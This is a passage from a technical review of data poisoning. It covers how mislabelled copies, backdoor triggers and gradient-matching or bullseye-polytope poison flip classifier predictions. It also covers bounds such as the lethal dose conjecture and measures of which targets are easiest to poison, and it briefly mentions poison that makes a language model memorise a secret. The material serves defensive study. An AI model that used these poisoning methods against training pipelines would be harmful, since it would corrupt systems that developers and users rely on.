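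If a linear classifier has d features but the clean data use only s independent directions, its memorisation capacity is at least d − s. For scanned digits, an unused direction could be a corner pixel that is blank in every clean image. The attacker brightens that pixel in some 7s and labels them 1. A large negative weight on the pixel fits these images without changing the score of any clean one. In the earlier calculation, an image with the brightened pixel has infinite leverage. The number of poisoned images needed does not depend on how many clean images there are, so the poisoned share of the training set can be vanishingly small.

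An ordinary 7 without a trigger has no such unused pixel. Manoj and Blum also prove that linear classifiers have zero memorisation capacity on data that fill a solid region with no gaps or dents. A flat boundary can't put one input from inside the region on the wrong side without also misclassifying some of the inputs around it. Copies of the target then have to outweigh the clean examples nearby, which is why the least-squares attack took 77 copies instead of one.

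A flexible model can be exposed even when the data leave no gaps. In another of their examples, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label changes s times over that range, and the learner's classifier may change label up to d times. The memorisation capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. If the true label changes twice and the classifier may change ten times, this lower bound is four. A learner limited to two changes could be just as accurate on clean data, but would have no spare changes for an attacker to exploit.

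The attacks in these theorems are backdoors, but the separation between accuracy and capacity also matters for targeted poisoning. Manoj and Blum stress that their idea of memorisation differs from Feldman's long-tail theory, in which a learner memorises because it would otherwise make more mistakes. In Manoj and Blum's account, the dangerous capacity adds nothing to accuracy. Real networks probably have both kinds, and one cannot tell from clean accuracy how much spare capacity a network has.

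Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, reaches a similar conclusion about model size for attacks on the whole model. He considers linear and logistic regression with D parameters, H honest examples and P poisoned ones, trained with defences that limit the influence of any one example. If D is at least 169H²/P², and under some further conditions on the data, the attacker can almost always choose poison that makes any desired set of weights a stationary point of training. With 100 honest examples for every poisoned one, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. In high dimensions, the corrections from honest examples point in nearly unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, while the attacker can make the corrections from poisoned examples all point the same way.

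Hoang also trained linear classifiers on random features of MNIST and of FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Under attack, their error on new images fell as he added features and then rose. The larger models were more exposed and less accurate once poisoned. The attack aimed to damage all predictions, so these results do not measure robustness on a single target.

### Poison that is not a copy of the target

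The most direct way to make a model misclassify a target is to have it fit a mislabelled copy of that target. An attacker who adds other images relies on the model to generalize the error from those images to the target, and greater capacity may make this harder.

The least-squares calculation extends to this case. Suppose the attacker adds b copies of a different image z, which has leverage h and clean score f(z). Let q = x · A⁻¹z, a measure of how strongly training on z affects x. The target's score then changes by

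bq(y′ − f(z))/(1 + bh)

If both clean scores are +1, the copies carry the label −1 and h is 0.013, the number of copies the attacker needs depends on q. For an exact copy of the target, q equals h and the attacker needs 77 copies. If q is 0.010, the attacker needs 143. If q is 0.006, no number of copies is enough, because the target's score never falls below about 0.08, even as the score of z approaches −1.

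A model that can fit each example separately has a high h and a low q. A few copies of the target can change its prediction for the target, but other poisoned images affect only its predictions for images close to them. The clearest case is nearest neighbours with K = 1, where a poisoned image flips the target if it is the closest training image and otherwise has no effect on the target. The formula also shows why clean-label attacks are harder to design. If the model already predicts the label attached to z, y′ − f(z) is close to zero and adding z changes almost nothing, so the attacker has to alter the image.

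In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, memorised training images mostly affected predictions on similar test images. When a training image raised the chance of a correct prediction on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Pairs with weaker effects usually still looked very similar.

However, similarity in a deep network depends on learned features as well as pixels. Granziol examined the last layer of features in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned by a backdoor. Adding the trigger reduced the distance between the average features of each of the nine other classes and those of the attacker's chosen class from 5.1–6.2 to 1.1–1.8. Images that looked quite different became nearly identical in the features the network uses for prediction. But these images all shared the trigger,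 whereas the target of a triggerless attack shares no such mark with the poison.

Research on privacy provides further evidence that poison can affect how a model treats different examples, because it shows that an attacker can increase memorisation as well as exploit it. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks that reconstruct training data, describes work by Tramèr and colleagues in which poisoning made a model memorise its training data more strongly, which made private information easier to extract. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports poison that makes a language model memorise a secret the attacker has never seen. Neither attack aims to cause a wrong classification.

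### Stopping early and tolerating wrong labels

If close fitting causes the exposure, fitting less closely should reduce it. A simple way to do this is to stop training before the network has fitted the odd examples. Granziol's experiments come close to testing this. He trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR photographs for either 90 or 450 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. Two percent of the data contained a backdoor, and training included a penalty for sharp reactions to small changes in the input.

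| Strength of penalty | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

Longer training raised both accuracy and attack success in every row. With the strongest penalty, it raised accuracy by 3.88 points and attack success from 6.63% to 70.68%. The short run with the middle penalty and the long run with the strongest one had almost the same accuracy (about 79%) and attack success (about 71%). At that level of accuracy, limiting the fit with a penalty or with less training made little difference. This is good evidence that accuracy and exposure can move together within one network design, though only for a backdoor.

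In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that several regularisation techniques made networks worse at fitting random labels without much effect on test accuracy with true labels. This suggests a way to reduce the fitting of single examples without losing much accuracy. Feldman and Zhang reply that even these networks memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the true training data almost perfectly. Partial resistance to random labels may therefore offer little protection against repeated copies of one image.

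The least-squares formula helps explain why the mild L2 penalty failed in the digit experiment. The attacker needs more than f/h copies, where f is the target's clean score and h is its leverage. The penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of A, which lowers both f and h. With a single feature, both fall by the same factor, so the penalty doesn't change the number of copies needed.

With many features, a very strong penalty does help. The number of copies the attacker needs approaches the sum of y_i(x_i · x)/(x · x) over all training images, so every clean image that overlaps with the target raises or lowers that number. If there are 6,000 images of each digit, and the average overlap with the target is 0.6 for the 7s and 0.3 for the 1s, the attacker would need about 1,800 copies. But the classifier would then only compare total overlap with each class, a cruder rule that will often be less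 accurate.

A method that tolerates wrong labels could do better by overruling a label only when many similar examples contradict it. Feldman's argument implies that this need not reduce accuracy on common kinds of images, because the rest of the data makes their correct labels clear. When the attacker's copy of the target is the only training example from its subgroup, there are no similar examples to contradict its label.

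## The view that accurate learners are harder to poison

If a learner can classify a target correctly after training on 50 examples, a training set of 50,000 contains enough data to teach it the right answer a thousand times over, and an attacker has to spoil much of that surplus. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) generalised this idea in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjectured that if the most data-efficient learner, meaning the one that can predict an input correctly from the fewest clean examples, needs n of them, a training set of N examples can tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Data-efficient learners usually also reach high clean accuracy, so this view predicts the opposite of the memorisation argument.

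Gao and colleagues had already proved that learning remains possible when the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the training set. Under the conjecture, each target also has a threshold.

### What the conjecture states

Take a target x₀ whose most probable label is y₀, in a task with k labels. Let n be the smallest number of clean, randomly drawn examples from which some learner predicts y₀ with probability at least τ, a constant such as 0.9. The conjecture is that for every N and every learner, an attacker can push the probability of y₀ down to 1/k or less while making, on average, at most

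c · N/n changes,

where c is a constant. Changes are insertions and deletions, as Levine and Feizi count them. The attacker knows the distribution that the clean data come from. The learner has to depend on its data, because a program that answers "7" to everything is immune to poisoning. In one of their examples, Wang and colleagues exclude such programs by requiring that swapping two labels throughout the training set also swaps the probabilities of predicting them.

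The number of examples needed to learn a target, n, depends on the target. On MNIST, 1s are usually easy to learn, while 6s, 8s and 9s resemble each other more and need more examples. The conjecture therefore allows robustness to differ widely within one test set.

Intuitively, if an attacker poisons one in every n examples, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. Even the best learner, if it needs n examples and gets no more, then cannot rely on its sample being clean.

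This argument suggests a ceiling of N/n on robustness. A developer can approach it by dividing the training set into N/n groups of n examples, training a model on each and letting the models vote, as Levine and Feizi do in Deep Partition Aggregation. Suppose N is 50,000 and each model picks the right label 90% of the time and the same wrong label otherwise.

| Examples needed (n) | Groups (N/n) | Lead of the right label | Changes needed to erase it |
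|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 80 votes | about 40 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 800 votes | about 400 |

A tenfold gain in data efficiency makes the vote ten times as hard to overturn. The numbers in the last column are smaller than N/n because the models sometimes err and because each changed vote reduces the lead by two. The conjecture does not specify such constant factors, but they matter to a developer who wants to know whether 40 or 400 changes are safe.

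### Where the N/n rule holds

Wang and colleagues prove the rule for two extreme kinds of data. In the first, every class corresponds to exactly one input, as if a perfect feature extractor had already sorted the images into k groups and the learner only had to match labels to groups. With ten classes and τ = 0.9, a learner needs at least eight examples by their formula. An attacker can defeat any learner by swapping the right label with another throughout the training set, which means relabelling 2N/k of the N training examples. For 50,000 images in ten classes, that is 10,000, or a fifth of the data.

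In the second, there are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. It needs on the order of m training examples for a good chance that the target is among them. The attacker deletes every copy of the target from the training set, which takes N/m deletions on average. When m equals N, the average is one deletion. Feldman's rare subgroups come close to this case, and both views imply little robustness for such targets.

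A more general argument treats learning as telling two data distributions apart. Let U and V be distributions of labelled data that call for different predictions on the target, and let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Wang and colleagues prove that telling U from V takes at least on the order of 1/δ examples. They also prove that an attacker can make data from U look exactly like data from V by altering, on average, δN of N examples. The attacker pairs examples from the two distributions so that most pairs are identical, and replaces only the examples that differ from their partners.

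They apply this argument to data in which each class forms a round cloud around its own centre. The correct label for a target is the class with the nearest centre. The attacker shifts the cloud of the second-nearest class until its centre is the nearest. This takes on the order of NΔ/k changes, where Δ is the total variation distance between the original and shifted clouds. A learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ examples.

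These two results do not prove the conjecture for this kind of data, because the second gives only a lower bound on n. A proof would also require a learner that needs only about k/Δ examples, and no such learner exists when the two centres are almost equally far from the target. For example, if two equally common classes lie on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the target is 0.1 closer to one centre than to the other, comparing the average positions of the classes gives the right answer 84% of the time from 400 examples. No unbiased learner does better. With N = 50,000 and n = 400, N/n is 125.

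A learner that compares medians withstands almost 1,000 replacements. About 4% of the 25,000 examples in a class lie between its median and a point 0.1 away, and the attacker has to move that many examples from one side of the median to the other. If the difference in distance is 0.05, n rises to 1,600 and N/n falls to 31, but the learner still withstands about 500 replacements. No fixed constant c covers all such cases, so when classes overlap heavily, N/n can be far too low a ceiling. The general relationship that Wang and colleagues describe still holds, since a clearer difference between the classes makes the target both easier to learn and harder to poison.

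The view that accurate learners are harder to poison fits better as a claim about the hardest data a learner might face. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and Karbasi (2022) consider an attacker who replaces a fraction η of the training set. If a family of classifiers contains one that makes no errors on clean data, the lowest achievable error under targeted attack (one minus accuracy under poisoning) is on the order of dη. Here d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. By standard learning theory, reaching an error of ε from clean data takes on the order of n = d/ε examples. The attacker can force the same error by replacing a fraction η = ε/d of the training set, or about 1/n.

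*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) covers the more realistic case in which no classifier in the family is perfect. The best learners in this case make random choices and have an excess error on the order of √(dη). Learning from clean data takes about d/ε² examples, so the tolerable fraction of poisoned examples is again about 1/n.

These theorems concern average error over a test set, whereas the conjecture concerns single targets. Wang and colleagues last revised their paper in October 2022, and no general proof seems to have appeared since.

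### Accuracy from features and accuracy from capacity

The theorem of Hanneke and colleagues also supports part of the memorisation view, because a family of classifiers with greater capacity, as measured by the VC dimension d, tolerates less poison at the same error. Whether accuracy and robustness rise together therefore depends on how the developer improves accuracy.

Adding capacity can make a learner more accurate, but it also makes single examples easier to fit. Better features or prior knowledge can also raise accuracy. A learner that already recognizes a slightly rotated 7 as a 7 does not need separate examples of every angle, so n, the number of clean examples it needs, falls, and there is more clean evidence against each poisoned example.

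The earlier leverage calculation shows both effects. Flipping a typical target took about N/D copies, where N is the number of training examples and D is the number of features. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is 77 copies. A least-squares classifier also needs at least D examples to determine its D weights, so N/D is roughly N/n for that learner, where n is the number of examples it needs. If 50 well-chosen features gave the target the same score, the attacker would need about 1,200 copies.

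Clean accuracy after training on the full dataset doesn't measure how well a learner does with less data. Suppose two learners both classify 99% of test digits correctly after training on 60,000 examples, but after training on only 600, one reaches 95% and the other 70%. The first is more data-efficient and could support a more robust vote among models trained on small subsets of the data.

The benefit also depends on the attacker being unable to tamper with the features or prior knowledge. If a developer takes features from a network trained on other people's data, an attacker may be able to poison that data instead.

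### Raising data efficiency in practice

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photos. They divided each training set into 50 to 500 groups, trained a small convolutional network on each group and combined the networks' votes. To raise data efficiency, they used AutoAugment, a set of ready-made rules for altering training images, such as by rotating them or shifting their colours. This builds in the knowledge that such changes don't affect the label.

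The networks with augmentation needed about half as much data to match the accuracy of the ones without on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on GTSRB. The researchers then increased the number of groups until the individual networks were about as accurate as before. On CIFAR-10, for example, 250 groups of 200 images could become 500 groups of 100. At a similar certified accuracy, the ensemble could then provably withstand roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

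The gain on CIFAR-10 was similar whether the augmentation rules were designed for that dataset or for ImageNet. But the new networks also trained for longer (600 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on GTSRB, compared with 200 for the old ones), with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. The experiment had no error bars. It shows that better training on small samples can strengthen this defence, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

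An improved certificate from a partition-and-vote ensemble is also not an independent test of the conjecture. The certificate grows with the number of groups by construction, so any method that maintains accuracy with smaller groups will improve it.

A second experiment tested whether the conjecture could explain an earlier result. Jia and colleagues had found that their nearest-neighbour defence tolerated much more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation when the developer accepted low clean accuracy. If the conjecture is right, the nearest-neighbour defence must use a more data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues noticed that it compared images by hand-designed summaries of their edge directions, so they built a simple neighbour-based learner on the same summaries. With this learner, their own ensemble became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence, which showed that the advantage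 had come from the summaries.

### Data on which linear classifiers resist poisoning

The n in the conjecture is usually unknown. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked for dataset properties that anyone can measure. They studied indiscriminate attacks that insert points into the training data, so they did not directly measure the robustness of single targets.

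They start from the scores that the clean linear classifier gives to the data and calculate three quantities:

- Separation: the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- Spread: the standard deviation of the scores within a class.
- Room for poison: the range of scores that permitted poison examples could receive.

When two classes are far apart and narrow, the boundary can shift somewhat without misclassifying many examples. If the attacker can insert examples only within a small range, none can be extreme enough to pull the boundary far. Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack exactly for classes that follow a bell curve along a line, assuming the classifier's weight can only be 1 or −1. For typical settings, the data were more robust when the classes were far apart relative to their spread and the range allowed for poison was small.

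They then ran four leading attacks on pairs of MNIST digits and on other two-class datasets, with poison equal to 3% of the training data. Enron contains spam and legitimate emails, Adult contains census records, and Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish. The results below are for a linear support vector machine.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase under attack (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
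|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean error is a poor guide to these differences. Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the boundary. The classifier then made almost no errors on clean data, but the attack did as much damage as before. Adult had by far the highest clean error and was among the hardest to poison. (Its two ratios come only from records that the clean classifier gets right. Over all records, its separation divided by spread is 1.45.)

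Two further experiments on 1s and 7s changed the properties directly. In one, the researchers replaced digits far from the boundary with repeated copies of digits close to it. Clean error stayed between 1.0% and 1.4%, but the damage from poisoning rose from 2.4 to 8.1 percentage points as the ratio of separation to spread fell. In the other, they left the clean data alone and let poison pixels take values up to ten times the normal maximum, which raised the damage to 15.6 points. Such images could not exist in practice, but the result shows a limit of the conjecture, because the damage grew more than sixfold while the clean data, and therefore n, stayed the same. The conjecture is about an attacker who may insert anything, so it can be too pessimistic when the developer restricts what an inserted example may look like.

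The most direct evidence that better features help against poisoning comes from an experiment with photographs of trucks and ships. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from two convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the deeper ResNet-18, taking ResNet-18's features at several stages of its training. Deeper and longer-trained networks gave features with better separation, and poisoning did less damage to the linear classifiers that used them. The damage had a correlation of −0.98 with both separation relative to spread and separation relative to room. When the researchers excluded all trucks and ships from the networks' own training data, the correlations were −0.66 and −0.90, respectively. These results come from only a handful of networks, and the attacker could not poison the data used to train them.

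The pattern weakened when the whole network was open to attack. With 3% poison and a recent attack, error rose by 9.6 points for a small convolutional network on MNIST and by 13.7 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, even though the ResNet-18 features were better separated. Separation alone did not predict the result, but because the datasets and designs both differed, the comparison can't show which difference caused it.

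Overall accuracy can also withstand much more poison than the prediction on a single target. Suya and colleagues point out that a 500-group ensemble on CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of zero at 250 changes, or 0.5% of the data, because 250 changed votes could overturn any one prediction. The strongest indiscriminate attack they knew of used 3% poison and lowered a standard network's accuracy from 95% to 81%. An indiscriminate attacker has to damage many predictions with one poisoned training set, whereas a targeted attacker can use all its poison against one prediction.

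Attacks on a chosen subgroup lie between these two cases. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Limits of Data Poisoning Attacks*, Suya found that class separation was also closely related to how well such attacks worked. For attacks on a single target, Suya and colleagues expect the target's position relative to the clean boundary to matter as well.

### Why an accurate model may fall short of the limit

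The conjecture defines n by the best learner available for the target, so the limit is the same for logistic regression and AlexNet when both train on the same digits. The more accurate of the two need not come closer to that limit. For example, if N/n is 1,000 but a network fits every training label, one mislabelled copy of the target is enough to make the network misclassify it.

Deep Partition Aggregation gets its robustness from training a learner separately on groups of the data and taking a vote. With 500 groups and a unanimous vote, it certifies a prediction against about 250 changes to the training set. With a single group, which is ordinary training on the whole dataset, the same certificate covers no changes. The network may be more accurate when it trains on all the data, but nothing in the procedure prevents one example from deciding the prediction.

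Simple models can also be far from robust. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives examples from a dataset of handwritten digits in which relabelling a single training digit changes a linear classifier's prediction on a test digit. For another test digit, changing the prediction takes two relabelled training digits. These are selected cases, and some of the targets may be ambiguous digits that would be hard to protect with any learner.

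A classifier that learns clean inputs from few examples is not necessarily safe from backdoors either. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues prove in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (2025) that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear regression, linear classifiers and two-layer neural networks. Because the trigger changes the test input, the number of examples needed to learn the unaltered input does not limit the attack.

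## The view that exposure depends on the target more than on the model

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. If an attack succeeds 79% of the time, every input may face roughly that risk, or the attack may almost always succeed on most inputs and almost never on a few. The earlier arguments both imply that rare inputs are easier to poison than ordinary ones, which suggests the second pattern. Xu and colleagues measured the differences between targets in a study first presented at a 2025 workshop as *Not All Samples Are Equal*.

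Xu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their main attack was gradient matching, which makes faint changes to correctly labelled training images so that training on them shifts the weights much as training on a mislabelled target would. The attacker could alter 500 images, or 1% of the training set. They took the first 100 test images of planes, tried to get the networks to classify each one as each of the nine other classes, and trained networks from eight random starts for every pairing of image and class.

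On average, an attack succeeded in 78.94% of its runs. But of the 900 attacks, 58.67% succeeded in all eight runs, while 17.44% succeeded in three or fewer. Luck can't explain this spread. If every attack had the same 79% chance of succeeding in each run, about 15% would succeed in all eight and about 1% in three or fewer.

### Measures of difficulty that need no attack

Xu and colleagues propose several ways to predict a target's difficulty from clean training alone. The simplest is ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA, which is the share of predictions during clean training that give the target its true label. The developer trains the network M times from different random starts, for N epochs each, and checks the prediction after every epoch:

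EPA = number of correct predictions / (M × N)

Ten restarts of 40 epochs give 400 predictions for each image. If the network first classifies one plane correctly in the third epoch of every run and continues to do so, 380 predictions are right and the EPA is 0.95. If it classifies another plane correctly only from the 31st epoch on, the EPA is 0.25, although the final networks classify both planes correctly.

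A variant, the dominant prediction score, replaces the true label with the label the network predicted most often, so it also works on unlabelled inputs. That label was correct for 99.55% of the highest-scoring fifth of CIFAR-10 test images and for 80.24% of all the test images.

EPA takes no account of which wrong label the attacker wants. The poisoning distance, written δ, does. Start from the clean network's weights w, pretend that the target carries the attacker's label, and compute the gradient g, which gives the direction in which the error on that label changes fastest. Then take a single step against it:

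δ = the smallest step size η for which the weights w − ηg give the attacker's label

A search that first doubles the step and then repeatedly halves the remaining interval finds δ to within 0.0001. Computing it for all nine wrong labels took 1.3 seconds per target and needed only the trained network, not its training data.

Poisoning distance is convenient, but it can miss how many training images resemble the target. In the earlier least-squares classifier, the attacker needed more than f/h copies of a target x with clean score f and leverage h = x · A⁻¹x, where the table A holds the information about the training images. If training minimises half the squared error and the wrong label is −1, the poisoning distance of the same target is f/((1 + f) x · x), which does not contain A. Two targets with equal scores and equal brightness would therefore have the same poisoning distance even if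 one had thousands of similar images in the training set and the other had none.

The third measure brings the clean data back in. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much poison it takes to make training settle at a given set of weights. Xu and colleagues put the question for the weights w′ that the single step reaches. Training can settle there only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples cancel out. Let g_c be the average gradient of the clean data at w′. The clean data then pull on the weights with a strength of w′ · g_c. In a linear model with c classes, one poisoned example can counter at most W((c − 1)/e) of this pull, where W(z) is the number w that satisfies w · eʷ = z. For ten classes the maximum is about 1.10. Dividing the pull by this maximum gives the budget lower bound:

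τ = w′ · g_c / W((c − 1)/e), or zero if this is negative

A τ of 0.002 means the attacker needs at least two poisoned examples for every 1,000 clean ones. Xu and colleagues apply a general form of the result to neural networks, where the computation takes about 30 seconds per target. The bound covers one particular set of weights, so it is not a certificate. An attacker might find other weights that also misclassify the target and take less poison to reach.

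### Consistently and inconsistently classified targets

For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each CIFAR-10 class. They attacked every image with all nine wrong labels and eight random starts for each label, 72,000 runs in total. In every class, the attacks succeeded less often on the high-EPA images. For planes, the success rates were 47.28% on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. For three car images with EPAs of 0.9988, 0.6775 and 0.0275, the success rates were 22.22%, 90.28% and 98.61%.

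The last of these cars shows a weakness in the comparison. Clean networks classified it correctly in fewer than 3% of checks, so there was often no correct prediction to overturn. For a later analysis, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label because the clean network already predicted the attacker's label. Most of these probably involved low-EPA images. If all of them did, they would make up about a quarter of the attacks on that group. But this alone can't explain the gap. Even if a quarter of the attacks on low-EPA planes succeeded for this reason, the others must still have succeeded about 92% of the time.

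An experiment with transfer learning avoids the problem. The developer freezes a network already trained on CIFAR-100 and trains only a new final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Xu and colleagues used only targets that every clean run classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision, an attack that makes poison images resemble the target in the network's feature space, succeeded on 1.2% of the high-EPA targets and 28.4% of the low-EPA ones. Bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target with poison images in that feature space, succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA targets and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones.

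EPA separates targets better when poison is scarce. Dogs are among the easiest classes to poison, and at a budget of 1% almost every attack on them worked. With less poison, the two groups came apart:

| Budget | Poisoned images | Success on high-EPA dogs | Success on low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.75% | 375 | 96.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 58.8% | 95.0% |
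| 0.1% | 50 | 26.3% | 66.2% |

In another test, with ten targets in each group, 50 poisoned images gave a success rate of 70.0% on low-EPA targets. On high-EPA targets, 750 poisoned images gave the same rate, and 2,500 raised it only to 72.5%. Xu and colleagues conclude that difficulty is largely intrinsic to the target.

The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, because the plateau may reflect the limits of gradient matching. All these attacks also keep the correct labels on the poisoned examples. If the attacker can choose any label and the network fits every training label, one mislabelled copy of any target is enough to make the network misclassify it, regardless of EPA.

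The contrast also appears in a second network design, VGG-13, a convolutional network with 13 layers. When the attacker wanted the label "bird", gradient matching succeeded on 21.9% of high-EPA targets, 78.1% of middle ones and 100% of low-EPA ones. With another wrong label, the figures were 9.4%, 96.9% and 100%. Bullseye polytope succeeded on none of the high-EPA targets, hardly any of the middle ones and about two-thirds of the low-EPA ones.

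The attack's success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. For planes, gradient matching succeeded 57% of the time with the hardest label and 74% with the easiest. For ships, the range was 67% to 93%. As expected, the average poisoning distance and the average budget lower bound were each larger for the hardest label than for the easiest in eight of the ten classes. For horses, neither was larger. The values for the two labels also overlap a lot. For planes, the poisoning distance δ averaged 0.119 for the hardest label and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030, so the distance of a single image is a weak guide to which label will be harder to produce.

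### Limits of the prediction

Choosing the 50 most and least consistent images in a class makes the difference look as large as possible. When Xu and colleagues picked 200 planes at random, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was −0.144. In a straight-line fit, EPA would account for about 2% of the variation, and with 200 images this correlation is barely distinguishable from zero. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511, or about 26% of the variation. The dominant prediction score correlated more weakly with the success of both attacks, at −0.095 and −0.390 respectively.

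The weak correlation and the strong contrast are compatible if the relationship is far from linear. Against gradient matching, the car with an EPA of 0.6775 was nearly as easy to poison as the one with 0.0275, and attacks on the middle group on VGG-13 succeeded almost as often as attacks on the lowest. The main difference seems to be between inputs that the network classifies correctly from the start and all others. EPA can therefore identify a small group of harder targets, but it ranks the rest poorly.

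A cheaper predictor would be the probability that the finished network gives the true label. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of planes that the attacker wanted to turn into birds:

| Group | Final confidence in "plane" | Average EPA | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 99.85% | 0.9955 | 46.8% |
| Lower EPA | 99.99% | 0.9249 | 90.5% |

The network was slightly more confident about the planes that were easier to poison, so its final confidence didn't predict which planes were vulnerable. The test was unlikely to show otherwise, though, because the researchers admitted images to the lower group only if the confidence exceeded 98%. The result shows that near-certainty doesn't protect an image, but a prediction made with 55% confidence could still be easier to overturn than one made with 99%.

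For simpler models, confidence does carry some information about exposure. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) searched for the smallest set of training texts whose removal flips a prediction, and *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* searched for the smallest set whose relabelling does so. In both, the size of the set correlated with the predicted probability but contained information that the probability lacked.

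The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The network was VGG-16, and the attacks could poison 50 of the 100,000 training images. Gradient matching succeeded least often on low-EPA targets, the inputs that the network classified least consistently. With one choice of wrong label, it succeeded on 65.6% of high-EPA targets, 84.4% of middle ones and 25.0% of low-EPA ones. With another, the rates were 78.1%, 93.8% and 53.1%. Bullseye polytope gave one result that fit the pattern and one that went against it.

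Xu and colleagues blame underfitting. The dataset has only 500 training images per class, so predictions change erratically during training and EPA becomes a noisy measure. Counting only the attacker's chosen label as a success may also contribute. With 200 classes, a clean network that misclassifies a low-EPA image will usually give it a wrong label other than the attacker's, and the attacker then has to displace that label as well as the true one. Such an image has a robustness of 0, but the low success rate makes it look safe.

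### Why some groups are easier to poison

The clearest evidence about what makes some targets harder to attack than others comes from attacks on subpopulations, which are groups of similar inputs, such as comments on one subject or photographs of people of the same age. The attacker wants the model to misclassify unseen members of the group without changing its other predictions.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked more than 12,000 groups in 1,430 artificial datasets with two features each. The classifier was always a linear support vector machine. For each group, they recorded the smallest number of added examples, as a fraction of the clean training set, that made the classifier misclassify at least half of the group.

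When the two classes overlapped heavily, nearly every group was easy to poison. In one such dataset, the hardest group to poison required 70 poisoned examples for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. When the classes were well separated, groups were harder to poison on average and varied more in difficulty. In one of these datasets, the number of poisoned examples required ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the number of clean ones. A highly accurate classifier can therefore have both weakly and strongly protected inputs.

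The difficulty of attacking a group correlated strongly with the amount of damage to other predictions, but had little correlation with the group's size or with the clean classifier's accuracy or loss on the group. To measure this damage, the researchers took many candidate classifiers that misclassify at least half of the group, chose the one that fits the clean training data best, and subtracted the clean classifier's loss from that classifier's loss. A small difference means that the boundary can move past the group without putting many other examples on the wrong side. If a group lies close to the boundary but has correctly classified examples all around it, every such movement also misclassifies some of those examples, and the attacker needs enough poison to outweigh them.

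This fits the failure of final confidence to predict exposure on CIFAR-10. Confidence reflects where the target lies relative to the decision boundary, but not how many other training examples keep the boundary from moving.

The same measure worked on Adult, the set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Plain descriptions of the groups were much less useful. Among women in clerical jobs with incomes below the threshold, flipping the predictions for those recorded as "not in family" took poison equal to 7% of the training set, or about 1,100 records. For those recorded as "unmarried", 2% was enough, or about 310 records. The two groups were similar in size, and the clean classifier labeled everyone in both correctly.

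As one might expect, groups were easier to poison when more people with the same description earned above the threshold, because those records already support the label that the attacker wants. But difficulty varied widely even among groups with similar shares of high earners. Suya reports in his thesis that some groups resist the best attacks known without any defence, although a better attack could still succeed.

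How the attacker chooses the group matters for neural networks too. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, divided CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters, added mislabelled images from one cluster at a time, and measured the drop in accuracy on test images from that cluster. On a small convolutional network, the average drop for the five worst-hit clusters was 18.7 percentage points when clusters were based on raw pixels. It was 32.7 points when they were based on the network's last layer of features, so images with similar features in the network are easier to poison together.

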